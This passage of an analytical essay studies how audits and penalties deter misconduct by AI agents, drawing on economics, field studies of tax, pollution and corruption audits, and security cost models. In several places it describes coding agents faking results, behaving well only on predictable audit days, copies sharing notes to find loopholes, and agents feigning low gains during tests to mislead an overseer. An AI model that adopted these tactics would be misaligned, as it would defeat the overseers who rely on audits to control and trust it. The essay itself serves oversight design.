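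This assumes the errors are independent. If all 100 estimates rest on the same guess about how much penalties deter the agent, the chance that at least one opportunity is profitable drops back towards 2.3%. But if that guess is wrong, all 100 are profitable.

An average detection rate can hide a kind of misconduct that is rarely caught. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes an economy of AI agents that put down deposits and lose them for misconduct. It estimates the chance of detecting each kind of attack, then uses the average to calculate the required deposit. But the estimated chance of catching an agent that manipulates timing ranges from close to zero under the weakest checks to at least 90% under the strongest. Suppose audits of the coding agent expose 10% of one kind of fake and none of another. If the overseer sees equal numbers of both, the average is still 5%, but the agent can avoid all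 risk by using only the second kind.

### Retries and copies

An overseer can also badly misjudge p by overlooking repeated attempts. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, the owner of a dataset with one bad item secretly registers five versions of it, perhaps with the items in a different order, and gets a separate draw of items to audit for each version. The owner then publishes a draw that missed the bad item. At a 10% audit rate, auditors catch the owner only if all five draws select the bad item, which happens one time in 100,000. This raises the required penalty from 9 to 99,999 times the gain.

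This weakens frequent audits much less. If auditors inspect half the items, five draws raise the required penalty only from 1 to 31 times the gain. Widespread cheating is also harder to hide. In a dataset of 1,000 items with a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance that ten bad items all escape the sample from 35% to 88%, but for fifty bad items only from 0.45% to 2.2%.

As a defence, Karamuk and colleagues propose letting an owner register only one dataset under an agreed name. After the draw, the auditors ask the registration servers which dataset that was, so the owner can't quietly abandon it. This doesn't help if the owner can create new identities for free and the auditors accept any of them. AI agents may have the same advantage if an overseer penalises a session or account and the agent can open another.

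Retries can make harm much more likely even when each one risks detection. Suppose an attempted break-in has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of being noticed, and otherwise the agent can try again without penalty. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is noticed will succeed half the time. The option to retry doesn't change whether the break-in is worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent, because the gain from success must exceed the penalty either way. But if an overseer underestimated the gain and planned for a 1% chance of harm, retries raise that chance to 50%.

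When agents are identical copies, a single mistake can affect all of them. Suppose an overseer of 1,000 agents has a 2% chance of misjudging what a fake is worth to an agent. If the agents differ and the errors are independent, about 20 agents fake, and more than 50 almost never do. If they are copies of one model in the same situation, there is a 98% chance that none fake and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 20, but a promise of at most 50 fakes now fails 2% of the time.

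Copies do make mass misbehaviour easier to spot. At a 5% audit rate, the overseer has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of the first 100 fakes. If the copies act one after another, the overseer may then be able to stop the rest, but not if they all act at once.

Using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in the failures. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), errors were more correlated between two strong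 models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Whether this holds outside simulated markets is an open question.

Correlated errors also weaken teams of AI auditors. If each auditor misses 10% of fakes, three auditors whose errors are independent would all miss only 0.1% of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three conventional machine-learning classifiers whose joint errors were 3.5 times as common as independence would predict. At that rate, all three auditors would miss 0.35% of fakes, and if they always missed the same fakes, the figure would be 10%.

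An overseer also can't get a much better estimate by asking more copies of one model. A formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) implies that m agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent agents. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent agents, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than two.

### When the agent misjudges the odds

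How much an audit deters an agent depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, doubted that most people would know their chance of a ticket if it were 2.74% for double-parking and 0.89% for speeding. They compared two policies for an act that does harm of 10. One catches 2% of offenders and imposes a sanction of 500, and the other catches 10% and imposes a sanction of 100. Both have an expected sanction of 10.

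Suppose that half the population overestimates the chance of being caught by one percentage point and the other half underestimates it by as much. Under the first policy, people expect a sanction of 15 or 5. Under the second, they expect 11 or 9. The rare, heavy sanction deters some people too much and others far too little, so it may be worth paying for more enforcement and imposing lighter sanctions. The argument requires only that errors shrink relative to the true probability as it rises. In the example, the second policy keeps its advantage as long as people misjudge the 10% by less than five points. A companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, finds that the largest sanction may also not be best when some offenders really are harder to catch.

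Bebchuk and Kaplow treat overdeterrence as harmful because some acts in their model do more good than harm. An overseer trying to prevent every violation cares mainly about agents that underestimate the risk of being caught. Individuals' errors in Bebchuk and Kaplow's model also cancel out across the population, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model might all err in the same direction.

Agents' estimates of the risk can also drift. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* points out that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. Deterrence therefore fades unless agents sometimes see others actually get caught. As a rough example, suppose an agent gives the announced 5% audit rate as much weight as 100 observations of its own. If it then sees 100 violations and no punishments, its estimate falls to 2.5% and the penalty needed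 to deter it roughly doubles. This can happen even if the overseer is catching the full 5% of violations, if it punishes them in private.

### When risk makes honest work less attractive

An overseer's estimates can also become wrong when the agents' behaviour changes the payoffs. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Agents in the model split their capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. Each agent values both its firm's expected profit and its own score on that task.

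Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more valuable. But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster, which would reduce profits without changing the agent's score. Honest work therefore becomes less attractive as a disaster becomes more likely.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that honest work is worth 10 to an agent unless a disaster wipes out the profit, and diversion is worth 6 either way. If the chance of disaster is 10%, honest work is worth 9 and the agent does it. If the chance is 50%, honest work is worth only 5, so the agent diverts its capacity, which makes a disaster even more likely. This feedback disappears if a disaster would reduce the agent's score by the same proportion as it reduces profits.

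In one of Pinter's numerical examples, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents with identical goals can end up diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. (There is a third equilibrium at about 35%, but small errors in what agents expect move them away from it.) An overseer who saw 3% diversion could easily conclude that the agents were nearly harmless. If the agents cared about the unauthorised task 18% more, only the high-diversion outcome would remain.

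These numbers are illustrative, and Pinter's attempt at realistic ones is more reassuring. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and got twelve sets of central estimates. Each implied a single equilibrium, with between 1% and 7% of capacity diverted, and the feedback from risk added at most 0.13 percentage points. But these estimates are the opinions of language models, and the low diversion came mostly from their assumptions. In two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

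### Leaving room for error

The simplest remedy is a larger margin. In the illustration with 100 opportunities, the overseer needs a margin of 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2 to keep the chance of even one profitable violation below 5%. For 1,000 opportunities, it needs 3.9. These increases seem manageable, but the figures assume that the overseer knows the typical size of its errors and that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. If large errors are more common, as in a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the required margin is 7.4 standard deviations for 100 opportunities and 16 for 1,000. Overlooking an entire category of gain would probably produce a very large error.

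Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine estimates with prior knowledge, which pulls extreme values back towards what one would otherwise expect. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from. He considers instead choosing the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still meet a minimum standard. Security researchers have also planned for a range of attacker payoffs. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a method that minimises the most a defender could lose by not knowing where in the range the true payoffs lie.

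If the overseer of the coding agent knows only that a fake is worth between 1 and 3, it can plan for 3 by either raising the penalty to 57 or keeping it at 19 and auditing 13.6% of the work. The second option takes more auditing but is less sensitive to a small error in p. Both options work only if the true gain is within the estimated range.

Limiting the possible harm doesn't require estimating G, p or R. If each of 1,000 agents can waste at most an hour of somebody's time, the total is at most 1,000 hours even if every agent violates. This works only if the overseer is right about the cap and the agents can't remove it or combine small violations into something worse. An adversary can also search for an action whose possible damage the overseer underestimated. Limiting harm still seems the safest remedy where a single violation could be catastrophic, although an agent with little power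 to do harm often can't do as much useful work.

Giving the agent fewer opportunities for violations reduces the number of estimates that have to be right. With 10 opportunities instead of 100, each with the same two-standard-deviation margin, the chance that at least one is profitable falls from 90% to 21%. Removing the opportunities with the thinnest margins should help more. This works only if the overseer knows what the opportunities are and the agent can't invent new ones. If removing an opportunity also blocks an honest way to finish the task, the agent gains more from the remaining violations.

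The overseer can test its estimates by giving the agent chances to break the rules. If the agent breaks none in 299 randomly chosen tests, the overseer can be 95% confident that it would break them in fewer than 1% of such situations. But this assumes that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested and that real opportunities resemble the tests. Estimates can also go out of date, for example when attacks become easier.

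An agent that knows the overseer is learning from its behaviour has a reason to mislead the overseer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies attackers who behave as if they had different payoffs. Suppose one of the coding agents that value a fake at 3 pretends to value it at 1. With the penalty at 19, it avoids faking in ten tests and gives up a gain of 1.9 each time, or 19 in total. If the overseer then leaves the penalty unchanged, the agent gains 1.9 from each fake in deployment, and after eleven fakes it has gained more than it gave up.

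Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that when an attacker misleads a defender that is trying to learn about it, the defender normally ends up with a strategy it could have worked out without knowing anything about the attacker. The defender does significantly better if it commits in advance to how it will respond to whatever it learns, because it can then account for the attacker's incentive to lie.

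Even if no one has manipulated the data, an overseer who uses them both to choose a policy and to predict its results can be too optimistic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that such predictions can be far too optimistic even when the model is accurate, the data come from a randomised experiment and the analysts evaluate the policy on separate data. An overseer should therefore test the chosen policy directly before relying on its predicted safety.

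## Field studies of people facing audits and fines

Researchers have tested audits and fines on taxpayers, village officials, polluters, fish sellers and parents. The largest body of evidence is about crime, where most reviewers agree that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. The criminologist Daniel Nagin came to this view in a 2013 review, which the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises for policymakers. Even very harsh punishment does little to deter offenders who see only a slim chance of getting caught. Nagin later narrowed the claim, in *Deterrence*, to the certainty of arrest, as opposed to the severity of the punishment that follows.

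*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. A more recent review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

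The deterrence inequality explains only a little of this, because it favours detection only slightly when penalties are large. For the coding agent with a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 19, a 10% rise in the audit rate increases the expected loss by 10%, and a 10% rise in the penalty increases it by 9.5%.

The rest of the explanation is probably psychological or social. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) mentions that people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, so a small change in a very low perceived risk may have a large effect on behaviour. A conviction also carries stigma whatever the sentence, at least for people without a record. Neither explanation obviously applies to an AI agent. Severity may still be the weaker tool for AI agents, but for a different reason, such as training methods that rescale large penalties.

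### Audits of roads and tax returns

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Officials could steal by billing for more rock, sand or labour than they paid for. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, the researchers announced before construction that the agency would definitely audit the road and present its findings at a public meeting.

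To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. On average, 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit rate and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, and it ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 in other versions of the calculation. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, which suggests that the threat of an audit reduced theft, not the auditors' corrections.

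Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept expense ledger or a purchase without written bids. Such lapses might embarrass an official but don't prove theft. So although the audit rate was 100%, the chance that an audit produced evidence strong enough for punishment was much lower.

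The actual penalties were mild. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and more often those who had stolen had to return the money publicly. But where the village head was up for re-election within two years, audits brought missing spending down to about 6%. So severity seems to matter here, perhaps because the usual penalty was so low.

The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. Auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but didn't check who had been given work. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of surveyed households had such work. Olken notes that officials worried about an audit might hire relatives because they trust them to work hard. However,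 villagers with many other social ties, who should also be easier to trust, were not clearly more likely to get work.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves. Handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%, but had no clear effect on total missing spending. It did reduce missing wages, perhaps because the workers who came wanted their own pay. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that these efforts had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. So an overseer who adds a second layer of monitoring can't assume the first will keep working as well as before.

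*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Evasion depended overwhelmingly on whether someone else, such as an employer or bank, had also reported the income. Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%, with almost nine tenths of the evasion coming from the other 5% of income. The type of income was not randomly assigned, so part of the gap could reflect differences between, say, employees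 and self-employed people. But the gap is so large that third-party reporting probably explains most of it. According to the NBER, the researchers concluded that evasion is low in advanced economies more because of this reporting than because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year, which suggests that they now thought detection was more likely. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated chance of an audit was higher.

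### Known schedules and frequent visits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Many sites take a reading only every sixth day to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

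The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day. At 490 sites that closed, it was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards, although the EPA's calendar still showed which days would have been monitoring days. These results make it hard to explain the gap by anything other than the monitoring schedule.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% if the county's average pollution level in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and was close to zero if the air had recently been clean. A county that breaks the limit faces expensive restrictions, so local governments have a reason to keep readings low. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings on monitoring days. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy.

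After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken readings and hardly changed on other days. This suggests that polluters mostly had not been moving their emissions to unmonitored days. The schedule therefore led them to cut emissions only briefly, on monitored days, and the readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

A random schedule with the same number of readings would have made this much harder, because nobody could have known in advance which days would have no readings. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would have cost more to administer.

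More frequent monitoring also helped. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did find gaming at such sites when they were far from a daily monitor. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

In Chile, however, more frequent inspections made enforcement less effective. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019, *Slippery Fish*) ran a large randomised trial of inspections to stop vendors from selling Pacific hake illegally. They varied how often inspectors visited and whether the schedule was predictable. To measure what vendors really sold, they sent mystery shoppers every day, who could buy fish that an inspector would never have seen.

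Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones. Frequent visits were meant to stop vendors from shifting their sales to other days and markets, but they backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. Mobarak explained in VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021) that less frequent enforcement makes loopholes harder to find. Suppose each visit gives a vendor a 10% chance of discovering something that inspectors never check. The chance that the vendor has found it is 34% after four visits and 88% after twenty.

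The two results are compatible. An air monitor records pollution whether or not the polluter understands how it works, so more frequent readings leave fewer days unwatched. A Chilean inspector could miss hidden fish, and each visit showed the vendor where inspectors looked. Frequent audits are therefore safest when the agent can't learn from one audit how to pass the next.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a campaign that discouraged customers from buying the fish. It produced two thirds of the gains of the best inspection policy at almost the same cost-effectiveness, and the government chose to expand it because it was easier to run. Vendors who hide fish from inspectors still have to show it to customers to sell it.

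Independent records still depend on the people who run them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for pollution monitors that went offline when local agencies expected bad air. They tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious shutdowns. In China, the government assigns outside firms to operate the monitoring stations. These firms are independent when assigned, but cities can still offer them business. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that cities awarded contracts to the firms running their stations, and that air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed. City leaders aged 58 and over, who were too old for promotion, didn't increase such contracts.

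### A small fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the best-known study of a penalty that backfired, and it examined an offence that parents could not hide. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late.

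Late pickups at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. When the centres dropped the fine for the last four weeks, the average rose further, to nearly 19. The four centres without a fine averaged 10 a week at the start and about 8 at the end.

Parents knew that the centre would notice if they were late, because a teacher had to wait with the child. Certain detection did not deter many of them, because being late was worth more to them than the 10-shekel fine. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter would have charged 7.50 to 10 shekels for that time. But the small size of the fine doesn't explain why more parents came late than before, since even a small fine should deter a few people.

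Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first requires only self-interest. The original contract didn't mention lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was probably the worst that could happen, and they still knew this after it ended. The second explanation is about social norms. Parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine made the extra time look like a service they could buy. This explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended only if we also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity after its price disappears.

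The economist Ariel Rubinstein criticised the original data collection, complaining in remarks quoted by Econlib that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres for 18 weeks, with some changes he had suggested, including permission to phone the managers. Lateness rose again after the fine began, and this time rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late already. The repeated result makes a fluke less likely, though a replication by an independent team would have been more convincing. In online surveys describing the same situation, people tend to say a fine would make them more punctual, but they may not behave that way.

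A laboratory experiment suggests that the effect of a penalty depends on the person and on who gets the money. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious job. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making them compensate the partner didn't change the average amount of work, because selfish participants worked more while those who usually cared about others worked less. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, the more caring participants kept to the agreement more often, perhaps because they could no longer see the payment as making up for their partner's extra work.

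### What carries over to AI agents

The findings on schedules should carry over to AI agents, because the effect depends only on an agent knowing when someone is watching and being able to act on it. The effect could be much larger with AI agents. A city can't shut down its traffic and factories every sixth day, which may be one reason the average gap was only 1.6%, but a coding agent could behave perfectly on the days it expects an inspection and fake every result on the others.

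Displacement should also occur with any agent that pursues a goal under a partial audit. Olken noticed the extra jobs for relatives only because his survey covered something the auditors ignored. An overseer of AI agents could similarly reserve some measurements for research, using them in neither audits nor training, so that agents have no reason to adapt to them.

The Danish result is probably the most useful, since it doesn't depend on how taxpayers feel about cheating. If a coding agent reports that it ran a test, the machine that runs the tests can keep its own record, and if an agent pays an invoice, the bank has a matching entry. A log that the agent writes about itself is more like self-reported income. Separate records work only while the agent can't edit them or influence whoever keeps them.

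The penalties in these studies are harder to apply to AI. Indonesian officials feared a public meeting and the next election, and many criminals fear prison. None of these has an obvious equivalent for an AI agent, so a guaranteed audit could achieve less with AI than it did in Indonesia.

Some people also obey rules out of habit or conscience. Danish taxpayers declared roughly 63% of the income that nobody else reported, although many could probably have got away with declaring less. Training may give a model similar habits, but an overseer can't assume so, and experiments on models are better evidence than studies of taxpayers. The day-care results could apply to AI under either explanation. If the fine affected parents by revealing the worst possible sanction, then telling an AI agent the exact penalty for a violation might have the same effect, even if the agent has no sense of guilt.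 If the fine removed parents' guilt, the result could apply only to models that have learned something like guilt.

People also learn slowly, and mostly from their own experience. In the illustration with the Chilean vendors, one vendor needed twenty visits to have an 88% chance of finding the loophole. Twenty copies of an AI agent that share their notes would need only one visit each for the same chance. An agent that forgets everything between tasks would learn nothing from its own audits, unless its developer trained a new version on the results.

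## The cost of attack in computer security

The police catch few of the people who attack computers over the internet, so the threat of punishment can't be the main reason most systems survive. Security economists have studied a different limit, the cost of the attack itself. Attackers pay this cost even if they aren't caught, so it could deter them even when the probability of detection is close to zero. If an attack costs C to attempt and has probability s of bringing in G, it is profitable on average only when sG is greater than C.

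### Charging spammers for computing work

Spam became an early test of this idea because spammers want money and earn very little from each message. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that every email carry proof that the sender's computer had solved a puzzle. A few seconds of computing would hardly bother someone who sends a few dozen emails a day, but it would force a spammer who sends millions to run many machines.

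Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to run, and advertisers paid about 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit it to that number. But the price of spam could rise in response, and advertisers could probably afford the 0.1 cents per message that spammers had once charged. About one message in 33,000 led to a sale, so advertisers would pay $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At the higher price, a spammer could pay for the machines and earn a modest wage from 2,000 messages per machine per day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

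The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, which left a margin of a factor of 33 between honest use and unprofitable spam. Spammers would buy fast machines, however, and even the best puzzles took four times as long on slow ones, which cut the margin to a factor of 8.

Spammers could also use other people's machines. Viruses had already given criminals control of perhaps a million computers, whose owners paid for the electricity. A puzzle costs such a spammer nothing and only limits how many messages each hijacked machine can send. Laurie and Clayton found that reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages per machine per day, only about four times average honest use. Each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes to solve.

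Many honest people send much more email than average. Among roughly 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.6% sent more than four times the average in a day. An equivalent hourly limit would have inconvenienced 13% of customers, because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of emails and switch it off again, whereas hijacked computers run around the clock. A burden on all users deters attackers only if they need to do vastly more of the burdened activity than honest users do, and here the difference was far too small.

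### Cutting off the money

Spammers also need a way to collect payments, which was much harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and studied the sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders and obtained bank details for 76 of them. Thirteen banks handled these payments, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam for such goods.

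The other parts of the business were cheap to replace. A new web domain cost less than $1 in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers cost about $200 if they were in Western countries and as little as $5 if they were in Asia. But Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone willing to set up a new card-payment account in less than five days, and the providers that took on such sellers withheld part of the sellers' revenue as security.

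Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and companies whose products were being copied began to file complaints against the sellers' payment accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effects in *Priceless*. They completed 429 purchases from 40 sales networks over two years and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a network after one of its payment accounts went out of use.

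| Next purchase from the same network | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to new banks, but these figures are weak evidence that complaints put sellers out of business. The last row is nearly the same for both groups. The difference was larger among software sellers, where purchases stopped for 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without, but these numbers are small.

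The sellers' own messages are more convincing. In November 2011, one software network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in an underground forum soon wrote that all the software networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because a software company targeted every network and every new account the networks opened. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough and had less effect.

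Even a successful move to another bank could be expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money too, often more than $1 million. An investigator could start the process with a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

Some sellers adapted by asking new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Like the Chilean fish vendors, they could not hide from inspectors without also hiding from customers. Others disguised what they were selling, and the share of drug sales recorded under a false category, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% by the end of the study. Two software networks kept their banks by dropping only the products of the company that had complained.

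### Why many weak systems go unattacked

Most internet users have some weakness that a determined attacker could exploit, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that this is because someone who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, for example, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

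Suppose learning a user's dog's name takes $5 of work and opens one account in 1,000, and each account is worth $1,000. An attacker who tried this on a million users would spend $5 million to steal $1 million. The 1,000 people with weak passwords are safe because the attacker can't tell them apart from the other 999,000.

Attackers who must put work into each victim therefore do best by targeting a few unusually rich ones. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, argues that such an attacker needs wealth to be concentrated among a few people and visible to outsiders. An attack that costs about the same regardless of the number of victims can reach far more people.

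Attackers also seem to ignore most software flaws. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams assume that turning a flaw into a working attack has a large fixed cost. Their model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of two million attack signatures supported these predictions. Allodi reported in the magazine *;login:* (2018) that a handful of flaws carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most others.

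None of this shows that an unattacked system is safe. Allodi's data mostly cover criminals who attack the internet at large. Someone who wants to sabotage one hospital doesn't need to profit from a million targets, and neither does an AI agent whose task is easier if it breaks into one server. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate where the stakes are very high, and argues only that it makes no sense for ordinary users facing criminals who want money.

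The protection also disappears if attacks become cheaper. If software could find each dog's name for 10 cents, the same attacker would spend $100,000 to steal $1 million. Nothing about the victims would have changed, and no one could have predicted the attack from their long record of safety.

### A recurring cost against a one-off gain

Some systems are designed so that the cost of attack is their main safeguard. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that strangers maintain without a central authority. In Bitcoin, participants called miners compete to add each new block of transactions by doing large amounts of computing, and the winner receives a payment. The record with the most computing behind it counts as the true one, so anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners combined can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice.

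Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, works out what it costs to make this unprofitable. Let F be the payment per block, N the amount of honest computing power and c the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes. Miners keep joining until there is no profit left, so

Nc = F.

An attacker needs A times as much computing power as the honest miners, where A is more than 1, for the time it takes to add t blocks. This costs AtNc. If a successful attack is worth V, it is unprofitable only when AtNc is greater than V. Replacing Nc with F gives

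F > V/(At).

The system has to make the payment on the left for every block, even if nobody attacks, while the attacker needs to collect V only once. Budish puts Bitcoin's payments in recent years at about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. Suppose an attacker needs 1.2 times the honest computing power for ten blocks. The attack costs 12 block payments, or $3 million, so the system is secure only against attacks worth less than that. Deterring an attack worth $3 billion would take payments 1,000 times larger, or about $13 trillion a year.

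The net cost of an attack may be much lower, because the attacker also collects the payments for the blocks in the rewritten record. Budish shows that these payments cover the whole cost if the attacker is as efficient as the honest miners, the attack doesn't lower the currency's price, and the puzzles don't get harder during the attack. He considers it unrealistic for all three conditions to hold fully.

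He compares Bitcoin to a bank protected only by a huge number of guards. An ordinary bank needs few guards because it can call the police, who protect many banks at once, and because the threat of prison deters many potential robbers at little extra cost, as in Becker's theory. An AI company that relies only on making each attack expensive is more like the bank that relies on guards, and must spend more whenever the possible gain from an attack grows.

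At least one attack on a smaller blockchain appears to have been very profitable. In August 2020, someone rented enough computing power to rewrite several thousand blocks of Ethereum Classic, a cryptocurrency that then used the same kind of security as Bitcoin. The analytics company Bitquery estimated that the attacker spent about $192,000 on computing power and used coins worth about $5.6 million twice, for a gain of about 29 times the cost. Renting kept the cost down because the attacker didn't own equipment that could lose value after the attack.

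### Confiscating the attacker's deposit

Budish estimates that an attack would be 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive if the attacker lost capital as well as running costs, and thinks this may explain why nobody has successfully attacked the largest cryptocurrencies. An attacker could lose capital if the attack destroyed confidence in the currency, making the attacker's specialised equipment worthless. But this would also ruin honest owners, and it would give anyone who wanted the currency to collapse a reason to attack.

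Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has used a more targeted approach since 2022. Participants lock up some of their own currency as a deposit instead of doing computing work, and the system can confiscate the deposits of those who cheat. Suppose an attacker has to lock up $1 billion and could otherwise earn 5% a year on it. A one-day attack costs about $137,000 in lost earnings. Confiscation raises the loss to $1 billion, about 7,300 times as much, and honest participants pay none of it. Confiscation is a penalty in the sense used earlier, so it works only if someone detects the attack and can still take the deposit.

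Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove when an attacker's deposit can be confiscated. There must be evidence that identifies at least some of the guilty participants. The honest participants must receive that evidence before the attacker can withdraw the deposit, and then agree on who loses what.

If honest participants may sometimes go offline, no system can guarantee all this against an attacker with half the resources. Suppose two equally large groups each produce a record without hearing from the other. One group is honest, and the other deliberately withheld its record and published it late. A newcomer can't tell which is which, so any rule that confiscated the dishonest group's deposits would confiscate the honest group's if the roles were reversed.

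The problem is even worse when messages can be delayed without limit. An attacker with a third of the resources can then send conflicting messages to two honest groups and sell everything before the groups compare what they received.

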